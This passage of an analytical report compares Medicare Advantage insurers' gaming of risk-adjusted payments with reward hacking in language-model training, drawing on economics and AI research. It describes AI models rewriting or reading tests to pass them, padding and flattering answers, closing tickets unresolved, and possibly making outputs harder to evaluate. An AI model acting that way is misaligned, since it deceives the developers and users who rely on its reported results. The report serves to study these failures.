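| True cost | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Flat payment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gain or loss under the flat payment | +3 | +2 | −5 |
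| Payment based on diagnosis | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Gain or loss when diagnosis counts | 0 | +3.5 | −3.5 |

Under a flat payment, the insurer does best by attracting healthy people, and Medicare overpays by $3,000 for each. When the payment depends on diagnosis, the insurer gains nothing from healthy people but $3,500 from each cancer patient in remission. Although the formula predicts costs better, the overpayment per enrollee has gone up.

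If the two kinds of cancer patient instead cost $7,000 and $12,000, the overpayment falls to $2,500 and the new formula helps. A better prediction therefore reduces the overpayment only if the remaining errors are small or hard for insurers to exploit. Thomas Scully, who ran CMS until 2003, described the change from an insurer's side: "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare is paying you $8,000".

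Insurers may also be able to predict costs better than the formula does. Research that the economists cite suggests that insurers can predict at least 20 to 25 percent of the variation, about twice what the formula explained.

Updating the formula can make the problem worse. If the cheaper patients with some disease leave traditional Medicare for MA, those who remain cost more on average, and the next update raises the weight for that disease. In the example of the two women, only the $16,000 patient would be left in the data, and Medicare would end up paying $16,000 for the one who costs $8,000. The effect on general payment rates is much smaller, because most people don't switch in any one year. The USC Schaeffer Center estimates that MA payments were about 1 percent higher in 2020 because cheaper people were missing from traditional Medicare's average.

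Brown and colleagues used deaths to test whether total overpayments fell after 2004. Deaths track costs closely and can be measured for everyone in MA, including people who had never switched. Among people with the same score, MA enrollees were less likely to die than members of traditional Medicare, and the gap was wider under the new formula than under the old one. From this they estimate an extra overpayment of $317 per enrollee a year, not counting the increases in general rates that Congress and CMS made in the same period.

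That conversion is rough, and other researchers disagree about the overall effect. The Schaeffer Center's review of earlier work lists several studies that found the new formula considerably reduced selection, and one that found about as much selection in 2006 to 2010 as before. Brown and colleagues suggest that rising general rates may explain a later fall in selection, since an insurer that makes money on almost anyone has less reason to select whom it enrolls. Their finding that the mix of people changed is better supported than their finding that overpayments rose.

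### How much insurers gain now

MedPAC projects that favourable selection will raise payments to MA insurers in 2026 by about 11 percent, or $57 billion of the $76 billion in extra spending. The commission can't observe what MA enrollees would have cost in traditional Medicare, so it estimates this in stages. It starts with the 8 million enrollees, about a quarter of the total, who spent at least two full years in traditional Medicare before switching, and compares their costs in the last full year with their predicted costs. Low costs in a single year are partly due to chance, so it then uses similar people who never switched to estimate how far costs would have moved back towards the prediction. Finally, it applies the results to the other three-quarters of enrollees, matching them by when they joined, whether they have Medicaid and how close they are to death. MedPAC concludes that MA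 enrollees would have cost 91 percent of what their scores predicted in 2023, which means that paying insurers the predicted amount would overpay them by about 10 percent.

The last stage is the most contested, because many MA enrollees were never in traditional Medicare. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* (2026) is by Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues at Humana, one of the largest MA insurers. They applied traditional Medicare's prices to the services in insurers' own records, and compared people who had switched from traditional Medicare with everyone else in MA. The others cost more relative to their risk scores than the switchers did, particularly at younger ages. This lowered the estimate of favorable selection for 2020 to 2022 to between 4.9 and 5.8 percent, from the 8.2 to 8.8 percent they got when they tried to reproduce MedPAC's method. But insurers'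 service records are incomplete, and the risk scores in this comparison include any diagnoses the insurers added. If either problem affects the two groups differently, the estimate will be wrong.

Spending from before people join Medicare suggests favourable selection into MA, meaning that the people who choose it tend to cost less than their risk scores predict. MedPAC cites a study of about 11,000 people who chose MA at 65, whose earlier spending was 13 percent lower, after adjustment for risk, than that of people who chose traditional Medicare. MedPAC calculates from another study that the difference was 23 percent among people with Medicaid. AHIP (2025), the insurers' trade association, promotes an analysis by the data company Inovalon that found people who join MA directly are less healthy than those who choose traditional Medicare. Even if that is true, selection could still be favourable,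 because a sicker person has a higher score and can still cost less than that score predicts, as the switchers after 2004 did. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) reports that another Inovalon study found more favourable selection among people who joined directly than MedPAC had estimated.

The Schaeffer Center's estimate for 2020 is 14.4 percent, which is higher than MedPAC's. The plausible range is therefore about 5 to 14 percent, but even the Humana researchers find a substantial overpayment. At their rates, favourable selection would cost Medicare roughly $30 billion in 2026.

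Crow and Fiedler (2025), in *Will Medicare Advantage's Rise Strengthen or Weaken Favorable Selection?*, find little sign that selection intensifies as MA grows. Some analysts had feared that it would, leaving traditional Medicare with increasingly expensive enrollees. But the next person to move to MA typically costs more than those already in it and less than those who stay in traditional Medicare, so each move raises the average cost of both groups. Crow and Fiedler estimate that if traditional Medicare lost half its 2022 market share, the cost gap between the two groups, after risk adjustment, would barely change.

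### What insurers do and what enrollees choose

MedPAC defines favourable selection as the gap that would exist "without any management or other intervention from MA plans". Savings from preventing hospital stays or refusing to pay for scans therefore don't count. But the definition does not exclude what an insurer does to influence who joins. MedPAC's list of possible causes includes benefits that put off people who cost more than predicted, alongside differences in how readily people seek care.

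Insurers must accept any eligible applicant in the areas they serve, on the same terms. They can still choose which hospitals and specialists to include, how much patients pay for each service, and where to advertise. Brown and colleagues found a hint that insurers used this freedom. The formula put breast and prostate cancer in one category, although breast cancer cost about $1,900 a year less to treat. After 2004, women in that category became more likely to join MA, but men did not. Patients don't know what Medicare pays for them, so a shift that matches the formula's errors suggests that insurers caused it. But the economists couldn't observe what insurers had done to attract these women.

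*Service-Level Selection* (Park, Basu and colleagues) found that the new formula made insurers less likely to avoid high-cost people, but that insurers then raised patients' charges most for the services that unprofitable patients tended to need. The evidence on advertising is conflicting. *Advertising and Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets* (Aizawa and Kim, 2018) found that insurers advertised more where they stood to gain more from selection, and that the advertising attracted healthy people who were new to Medicare. *Advertising in Health Insurance Markets* (Shapiro, 2016) found that television advertising had little effect on enrolment and worked better in less healthy counties, which is the opposite of what selection would require.

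Much of the sorting could happen without any such effort. Someone who sees several specialists has good reason to avoid a plan that has a limited network and requires the insurer's approval before treatment. In the survey that Brown and colleagues used, only people in excellent health rated their care in MA above care in traditional Medicare, and the sickest enrollees were the most likely to leave. KFF finds that people who leave MA go on to cost more than similar people in traditional Medicare, and that care in skilled nursing facilities accounts for a third of the difference. They may have left because they couldn't get care they needed, or because they wanted a wider choice of providers.

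Researchers struggle to separate insurers' efforts to select enrollees from enrollees' own preferences. A limited network, for example, can lower prices and help doctors coordinate care, but it also discourages people with expensive conditions from enrolling, whether or not the insurer intended that. No one has credibly divided the $57 billion between the two causes, and some of it would exist even if no insurer had ever tried to select enrollees.

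### When low cost doesn't mean low need

All these estimates rest on the assumption that the right amount to pay for a person is what traditional Medicare would have spent on them. Suppose the two women predicted to cost $12,000 are equally ill, but the first costs only $8,000 because she can't get an appointment with a specialist. A payment of $12,000 is more than traditional Medicare would have spent on her, but too little for the care she needs. If the prediction of cost were perfect, her insurer would be paid $8,000, as though she received less care because she was healthier.

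*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The algorithm predicted each patient's future spending, did not use race, and was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. The study compared its scores with the health records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one hospital. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic referral, however, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. At the same level of illness, Black patients' care had cost about $1,800 less per year, partly because they had poorer access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of referred patients from 18 to 47 percent.

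The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84 percent. Within days of publication, New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose Optum unit sold the algorithm. In 2024 a federal rule required federally funded health organisations to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from such tools.

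Medicare's payment formula still predicts spending. Brown and colleagues calculated that Hispanic patients with heart failure cost $3,500 a year less than the new formula would pay for them, which made them attractive to insurers. They suggested that CMS could add characteristics such as ethnicity to the formula for diseases where these predict cost. This would remove the insurers' gain, but if these patients cost less because they get less care, it would also reduce the money available to treat them.

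## The case that reward models fail for the same reason

Insurers search charts for missing codes because their payment depends on codes. Medicare pays for a score that covers only part of what the program is meant to achieve, so insurers put effort into raising the score. On this view, a model trained on a reward model is in the same position. The argument requires only a measure that leaves out part of the goal and a process that strongly optimizes that measure, so it applies even if the insurer isn't greedy and the model isn't scheming.

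Wang and colleagues call their version the Proxy Compression Hypothesis in their survey of reward hacking. Developers reduce truthfulness, tone, safety and much else to one number, so very different answers can get the same score. Training then favours whichever answer is easier to produce. Diagnosis codes have the same defect, as the toe test for artery disease showed.

### Paying for part of a job

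Economists analyzed the same problem in employment long before anyone trained a reward model. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking.

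In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. Effort benefits the employer but is a burden to the worker, who earns a fixed wage plus a bonus rate times measured performance. The worker adds effort to a task until the extra pay no longer outweighs the extra burden. The bonus's effect on unmeasured tasks depends on how the tasks interact. If drilling for tests leaves a teacher too tired for creative lessons, the two are substitutes, and a bonus for test scores draws effort away from creative teaching. If one kind of teaching makes the other easier, they are complements, and the same bonus increases effort on both.

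When the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate comes out as:

bonus rate = value of tested teaching − (value of untested teaching × displacement)

Displacement is the amount of untested teaching lost for each extra hour of tested teaching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of tested teaching is worth $10 and an hour of untested teaching $12. If an extra tested hour displaces half an untested one, the best bonus is $4 an hour, well below the tested hour's $10 value. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is minus $2, so the school should discourage drilling. If the two are complements, and an extra tested hour adds half an untested one, the best bonus is $16. When test scores are noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, all these bonuses move closer to zero.

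Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. If a job done without attention to detail is worthless, and the contractor will do a certain amount of work without an incentive, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time.

They also note that a worker can sometimes raise the measure without doing the work, for example by manipulating accounting figures. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave pupils test answers to improve her own performance rating. Reporting diabetic cataracts in people with plastic lenses is more like giving out test answers than neglecting creative lessons.

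*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that pay based on anything other than the employer's own objective generally produces less than the best possible result, even if the worker is indifferent to risk. The size of the loss depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

An invented example shows why a better bonus rate can't fix this. Suppose an insurer makes home visits to two patients. Each unit of effort on either visit adds 2 to the measured score, but only the first patient's health improves, also by 2 per unit. The cost of each visit is half the square of the effort put into it. Ideally, the insurer would put two units into the first visit and none into the second, for a benefit of 4 at a cost of 2. But Medicare can't tell the visits apart and can only set a rate per point of score. The best rate is half a dollar for each dollar's worth of score,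 which leads the insurer to put one unit into each visit. The benefit is then 2 and the cost 1, so the net gain is 1, half of the ideal. A higher rate would increase effort on the useless visit as well as the useful one.

### Applying the result to AI

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that reward hacking is an unavoidable result of training on an incomplete evaluation, whatever the training method. They start from five axioms:

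1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
3. Training works, in the sense that the model's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The model has a limited budget of effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. When a model can combine tools, the number of dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools, because each pair can work together well or badly.

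The proof also needs an assumption that they state separately. The model has to behave as if it were maximising a weighted sum of quality on all the dimensions, with diminishing returns to effort on each. The weights are:

measured dimension: λ × reward weight + (1 − λ) × true weight

unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ) × true weight

The true weight is how much the developer cares about the dimension. The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, measures how far the reward, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the model. Whenever λ is above zero, the unmeasured dimensions lose weight relative to the measured ones. The model therefore gives them less effort than the developer would choose with the same budget, and overall quality is lower than that budget allows. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's substitutes case, as Wang and Huang acknowledge.

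The paper adds a way to predict the direction of the distortion. A developer can calculate how strongly a reward model responds to each feature of an answer, whereas an employer can rarely examine a performance measure this way. Wang and Huang divide the weight that drives the model by the true weight to get a distortion index for each dimension. If human judges struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing error, the reward model will put too much weight on pleasing the user, and the index predicts flattery. If judges tend to prefer longer answers, the index predicts padding.

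The fifth axiom also leads to a result about tools. If every pair of tools adds a dimension, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer who runs five checks per tool would then cover at most about 91 percent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. But this assumes that a fixed share of all pairs interact, however many tools there are. If each tool interacts with only a few others, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of tools, and the developer can keep covering a similar share of them. The count also doesn't reflect how much each dimension matters.

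The second axiom has a related weakness. A single score for the whole result could, in principle, weight every dimension correctly, and a model that maximised it would do exactly what the developer wanted. Wang and Huang reply that compressing all the dimensions into one number loses the most information. That is true, but a model doesn't need separate scores for accuracy and clarity if the total is right. The distortion comes from wrong weights, which every real reward model presumably has, and not from the small number of outputs.

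Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable model will spend effort on making its outputs harder to evaluate.

### Whether true quality falls

Falling short of the ideal is different from getting worse. Suppose a developer cares equally about two dimensions, and quality on each is the square root of the effort it receives. The reward covers only the first dimension, at its true weight of 1. Before training, the model wastes 40 of its 100 units of effort and splits the rest evenly between the two dimensions. The numbers are invented, but they satisfy Wang and Huang's assumptions.

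| | Effort on measured dimension | Effort on unmeasured dimension | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best use of the budget | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| Before training | 30 | 30 | 11.0 |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| Trained, λ = 0.98 | 99.96 | 0.04 | 10.2 |

With λ at 0.5, the model neglects the unmeasured dimension more than it did before training, but true quality rises because the model no longer wastes effort. With λ at 0.98, the neglect is so severe that the developer would have been better off not training it. Wang and Huang's theorem applies to both trained rows without distinguishing between them.

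The example also shows a mistake in their index. They say that a measured dimension gets too much effort only if its index is above one. In the third row the index is exactly one, but effort is 80 where the ideal is 50. When the budget is fixed, effort taken from the unmeasured dimension shifts to what is measured, so the cut-off is below one, at about 0.79 here. The index still correctly identifies which of the two dimensions gains effort from the other.

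*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to the starting policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in that policy's behaviour, so that it was a reasonable choice, and training on it must leave the true reward lower than it was at the start. This definition is narrower than the usual one, and only the last row of the table meets it.

They tested it in simulations, including one in which a few self-driving cars influence the traffic around them. The aim was short commutes and the proxy was average speed. When trained on speed alone, the cars blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while everyone behind them waited indefinitely. The true score, where less negative is better, fell from −2.28 to −57.38. When training also penalised departures from ordinary driving, the best true score was −1.15, better than the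 starting −2.28. The same proxy made traffic better or much worse, depending on how far training could move the cars from ordinary driving.

In a simulation of insulin dosing, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A penalty on changes to individual doses, similar to the drift penalty used for language models, left patients slightly worse off than the starting policy did, because small reductions in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing departures from the starting policy in both the patients' condition and the doses worked much better. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a language model trained against a small reward model could also gain or lose true quality, depending on the penalty.

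The economic argument therefore shows that effort will be misdirected, but not whether anyone will end up worse off than before. The same uncertainty applies to Medicare, where insurers arranged home visits to collect diagnoses, but the visiting nurses also called ambulances for people who needed them.

### One formula for an insurer and a policy

Computer scientists call it strategic classification when people change their data in response to a known scoring rule. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) traces the framework to a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues and applies it to diagnosis coding in Medicare Advantage, mainly to study which diagnoses CMS should drop. Its model of an insurer matches a simple model of a policy trained on a reward. This comparison is the report's own derivation, not a published result.

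Take the insurer first. Let w be the list of weights in the payment formula and a the list of changes the insurer makes to the diagnoses it reports. The score rises by wᵀa, which means multiplying each change by its weight and adding up. The changes cost the insurer ½aᵀHa, where H is a table (a matrix) of recording costs, expressed in the same units as the score. The cost is quadratic, so each additional code costs more to find than the last. The insurer stops when the next code would cost as much as it brings in:

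w = Ha, so a = H⁻¹w

The score rises by wᵀH⁻¹w. If the cost of one diagnosis doesn't depend on the others, H⁻¹w is each diagnosis's weight divided by its cost.

For the policy, describe each answer by a list of numerical features, such as its length and how confident it sounds. Suppose that in the starting model's answers these features follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Its covariance matrix, Σ, records how much each feature varies and how they vary together. Let the reward be the features multiplied by weights w. The best policy under a drift penalty gives each answer its starting probability times e^(score ÷ β), as explained earlier. For a normal distribution, that leaves the spread alone and moves the average:

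shift in the average = Σw/β

The score rises by wᵀΣw/β. The penalty for a shift of a is ½aᵀ(βΣ⁻¹)a, which is the insurer's cost with βΣ⁻¹ in place of H. Training can therefore shift a feature with little penalty if it already varies a lot between the starting model's answers, much as an insurer can add a diagnosis cheaply if a quick screening test will produce it.

Suppose one diagnosis has a weight of 0.4 and a recording cost of 4, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a recording cost of 1. The insurer raises the rate of the first by 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.1, or ten more cases per hundred enrollees, and the rate of the second by 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.2, or twenty more. Given the same weights, a policy with β = 4 and two independent features with variances of 1 and 4 shifts those features by the same amounts, 0.1 and 0.2.

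| | Diagnosis that is hard to add | Diagnosis that is easy to add | Total rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.2 | |
| Contribution to the score | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| After halving the second weight | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| After halving both weights | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The easy diagnosis has half the weight of the hard one but inflates the score as much. Halving the easy diagnosis's weight cuts its contribution to a quarter, because the insurer adds half as many cases and each is worth half as much. Doubling the recording cost, or β, only halves the inflation. If the costs of two diagnoses interact, halving one weight also changes how many cases of the other the insurer adds, but halving every weight still cuts the total inflation to a quarter.

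Part of the agreement comes from the assumptions, since any two systems that maximise a linear reward minus a quadratic cost will behave alike. The policy's quadratic cost follows from the normal distribution and the standard drift penalty, but the insurer's is a guess. Software that has searched one chart can search the next for about the same price, and an insurer can't report a disease in more than 100 percent of its enrollees. Real answers don't follow a normal distribution, and a real reward model isn't linear. The derivation also assumes that training reaches the best policy, and it ignores the insurer's choice of whom to enrol.

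The linear model's most serious omission is that it can't show true quality rising and then falling as optimisation increases, which is the pattern that worries AI developers most. Suppose each unit of the first feature adds 0.4 to true quality and each unit of the second subtracts 0.1. The shifts in the table then change true quality by 0.04 − 0.02, a gain of 0.02. If the second feature subtracts 0.3 per unit instead, the result is a loss of 0.02. Halving β doubles every shift, and so doubles the gain or the loss. More optimisation therefore always moves true quality further in the same direction. True quality can rise and then fall only if some harm grows faster than the shift itself. For example, a little extra detail may improve an answer, while a great deal makes it unreadable.

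### Choosing patients and changing codes

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can stop tracking its goal. In the regressional type, selecting the highest scores also selects for chance errors that raised them. In the extremal type, pressure to raise the measure pushes it into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds, as when wind exceeds the speed a gauge was built for. In the causal type, someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal. In the adversarial type, someone with different aims exploits the measure, often through one of the other three mechanisms.

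Insurers' responses to Medicare's payments belong mostly to the adversarial type, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide further. They use the story of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to kill. This is a normal cobra effect because the breeders created a new source of dead snakes. Upcoding works the same way, with chart searches and toe tests as new sources of codes. Even a correct code from a new source may not predict the same cost as the codes CMS used to set its weights.

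An insurer can enroll people whose costs the formula overpredicts, like the cheaper of the two women with the same score, without changing anyone's diagnosis codes. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response a non-causal cobra effect, because the agent only selects from existing cases and so makes an ordinary error in the measure matter more. The label fits only to the extent that insurers, rather than enrollees' own preferences, cause the selection.

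Inflating codes and favouring simple cases can substitute for each other. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, simulated hospitals that could do either. When audits stopped the inflated coding, selection of simple cases more than doubled. The researchers wrote the rules for how the hospitals respond, so the result illustrates how blocking one response could increase the other, but it is weak evidence of how large the increase would be in practice.

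A trained policy has features of both selection and coding. Mathematically, the best policy only reweights answers the starting model could already have given, which resembles choosing enrollees. But the policy can't choose its questions, and someone who asks the same question before and after training sees the answer change, which looks more like a new code on the same patient's record.

The regressional type applies to reward models even when nothing else goes wrong. If true quality and the reward model's errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores four points above average is on average only two points better. Selecting on the score still improves quality, but by half as much as the score suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on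 how common very large errors are. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Harm is more likely when the errors have a long tail, meaning that huge errors are not especially rare.

Answer length is an example of the causal type. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training then produces long answers that are no more informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives this example. It says that no adversarial failures were expected in its experiments, because the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warns that its findings might not hold for stronger models. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues lists rewriting the tests as one way models now game coding tasks.

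### When a proxy is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy can be optimised to any degree without doing harm. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, they are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

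Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth one point. If the owner rewards it for the attic only, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (one point to zero) but is truly worth less (one point to two). If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable even though the proxy leaves out the kitchen, because no set of rooms that scores higher on the proxy than another is truly worth less.

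That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages half a point on both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans only the kitchen scores zero on the proxy and one point on the true reward, so the worse robot now scores higher on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomised policy is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. If the list of policies is finite and they don't all behave identically, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't a copy of the true reward.

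A language model is a randomised policy because it assigns probabilities to its answers, so almost any real reward model is hackable in this sense. Almost any payment formula is hackable too. The definition would put Medicare's old formula, based on age and sex, in the same class as the one based on diagnoses, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even if the only disagreement involves a policy that training would never find. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue doing so. A hackable proxy may also never be hacked, if optimisation is limited or happens to take a harmless path. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025)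 adopts the less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which the only test is whether the policy that maximises the proxy is worse than the starting one. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deployment.

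## The case that insurers and trained models differ too much

An insurer wants profit whether or not Medicare has a payment formula. It reads the formula, works out which diagnoses raise its payments, and hires people to find them. A language model in training earns no money and may never see the rule that scores it. The same equation can describe the outcome in both cases, but it omits the process that produced it, and the difference in process could matter a great deal when someone tries to stop the gaming.

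The arguments in this case come from writers on AI and on contracts. Their application to Medicare insurers, and the judgments about whether each difference counts for or against the comparison, are original to this report.

### Wanting profit and being shaped by reward

The AI researcher Alex Turner states the difference most strongly, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In Turner's account, reward is a signal that causes the training algorithm to strengthen whatever computations led to it, rather than a payment that the model comes to value. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. When the button is pressed, the robot's network is processing bins and rubbish, so the press strengthens its routines for spotting rubbish and throwing it away. If the robot later learns that the button exists, it has no obvious reason to seize it,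 because training never strengthened any computations about the button.

Turner rejects the reply that training must produce something that pursues reward because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that have it as their main goal. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it in training. If the target a robot must reach is always the only red object in the room, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

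Turner limits the argument to algorithms that adjust the policy directly from rewards, including some that are common in language-model training. The essay also leaves open what happens when training starts from a language model. This is a large gap because such a model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards, tests and cheating, so it may already produce thoughts about the score that further training could strengthen.

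Gaming doesn't require a motive, though. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, which removes the classical source of conflict between employers and the people they hire. But an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may still close them unresolved.

Models have no profit motive, so the Medicare record is too pessimistic a guide to them in one respect. An insurer that loses one source of extra codes has a financial reason to look for another, while a model that merely has a habit of padding its answers won't look for a substitute (though further training may happen to produce one). The record is too optimistic in another respect, because a model's habits are stored in its parameters and persist after the reward stops. An insurer loses interest in a diagnosis once Medicare stops paying for it. UnitedHealth's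 lawyer said that the company dropped the toe test for artery disease after Medicare's rules changed. A model that learned to write code just to pass tests may keep doing so for users who never score it.

### Reading the rule in advance

CMS publishes the weights before the payment year begins, so an insurer can work out what a diagnosis is worth before anyone has recorded it. Training, by contrast, can reinforce only what the model happens to produce. If a training run scores a million answers, a trick that the model would use once in 10,000 answers will turn up about 100 times, and training can build on it. A trick that it would use once in a billion answers has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up at all. Because an insurer can find a valuable diagnosis without stumbling on it first, the Medicare record is again too pessimistic a guide to how trained models will behave.

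*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which concerns AI assistants that work for the same person over weeks, argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. The paper therefore measures how much an agent's behaviour changes with the contract's terms. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead assume that their worker finds the best response, which is reasonable for an insurer with a finance department but much less so for a half-trained policy.

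But a model that can't represent the rule can still exploit it, and this makes gaming harder to catch. Insurers that plan their gaming leave evidence, such as the email and the training manual about the toe test. Training can reward a trick that no one planned, and the developer may see only a rising score.

The difference is also shrinking. A coding agent can read the file that contains its tests, much as an insurer reads CMS's rate announcement. It can then work out a way to pass them that it would almost never have found by chance.

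### What gaming costs

Insurers pay coders and nurses to find diagnoses, but they risk legal trouble if they report false ones. In March 2026 Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to settle federal allegations of false diagnoses, according to Health Capital Topics' *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Under the Microscope*. The government alleged, among other things, that Aetna had reported morbid obesity in people whose body mass index ruled it out. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that human agents know they can suffer financial and criminal penalties, while software agents cannot suffer them.

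The closest equivalent in training to an insurer's cost of gaming is the drift penalty, which grows as a model moves away from its original behavior. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the language model as an agent under contract and finds that a penalty of this kind, by limiting the model's response to the reward, changes the optimal contract. The developer chooses the size of the penalty. CMS has no similar control because it can't make chart searches more expensive, and software is probably making them cheaper. The drift penalty also applies at every training step, whereas an insurer pays for a false code only if someone catches it. Medicare is therefore too pessimistic a precedent for how well a developer can discourage gaming.

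Comparing the drift penalty to the False Claims Act is too hopeful, because the Act punishes only false diagnoses. The drift penalty discourages a truthful improvement as strongly as a flattering lie if both are equally far from what the starting model would have written. A developer who relies on the penalty alone can therefore suppress gaming only by giving up some of what the model would have learned.

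### Courts, norms and incomplete contracts

No contract covers every case. According to *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) interpret the reward model as a contract and reward hacking as a consequence of its gaps. They argue that contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and culture supply the missing terms. A homeowner who hires someone to paint the front of the house needn't specify in the contract that the windows should be left clear.

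Medicare's formula gave a weight to diabetic cataracts but had no term for patients whose natural lenses had been replaced with plastic ones. A coder who knows about the replacement can still see that a cataract code is false, and so can a judge. If a reward model gives a wrong answer a high score, nothing else in a simple training run overrules it. Training also has no counterpart to the nurses and other clinicians who objected to the screening tests for artery disease. Insurers gamed the formula despite these restraints, so gaming may be worse without them.

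A language model does, however, start with what it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including a lot about law, manners and professional duty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on building AI that can connect an incomplete contract to this surrounding structure as people do, and a pretrained model may already do part of this. The drift penalty would then help preserve what the model has learned.

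That may not achieve much. Courts and norms didn't stop insurers from collecting accurate diagnoses that didn't change anyone's care, such as senile purpura. A model that respected every law and social convention could still do the equivalent.

### What principal-agent theory leaves out

Economists call the party who delegates a task the principal and the party who performs it the agent. In most of their models, the agent makes only modest gains at the principal's expense, but this doesn't show that delegating to AI could do only modest harm.

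Most principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take but can't observe which one it took. Many worries about AI concern harmful actions that nobody thought of. An economist can add such an action to a model and reward the agent for an outcome that the action produces. The agent then takes the action and the principal suffers, but this result follows so directly from the assumption that we learn little from it. Economists also can't use the theory to estimate how likely a developer is to overlook something.

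Principal-agent models also usually assume that someone can enforce the contract, and they rarely include a principal who is less capable than the agent. Their conclusions often change when the assumptions do. Any guidance they do offer for AI is mixed. Agents gain more when tasks are complex and hard to monitor, but they gain less when the principal can easily replace them, and copying an AI model is much easier than training a new employee.

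Medicare's record fills one of these gaps. In the standard models, the principal knows every option open to the agent. The designers of the 2004 formula worried about discretionary coding in general, but they probably did not foresee laptops that fill a "diagnosis cart" during a visit to a patient's home. The record therefore shows what can happen when the principal doesn't know all the agent's options.

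The Medicare precedent is less informative about agents that are more capable than their principals. Insurers know more than CMS about their enrollees, but their employees aren't vastly more intelligent than the people at CMS. If future models outstrip the people and systems that score them, Medicare will be too optimistic a guide. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* discusses a related claim, that machine learning favours easily measured goals over hard-to-measure ones much more strongly than human institutions do. The post doubts that the resulting failures are likely enough to worry about, though it doesn't call its objections decisive. A reliable comparison would have to measure how strongly machine learning and human institutions each favour easily measured goals.

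### Resetting a model

A developer can put the same question to a model a thousand times, compare the answers with those of earlier versions, and change one part of the reward to see the effect. If the results are bad, the developer can discard the model and start again from a saved copy. CMS can't rerun 2019 with different risk-adjustment weights. CMS took three years to phase in its latest formula, and insurers kept their staff, software and knowledge of what had worked.

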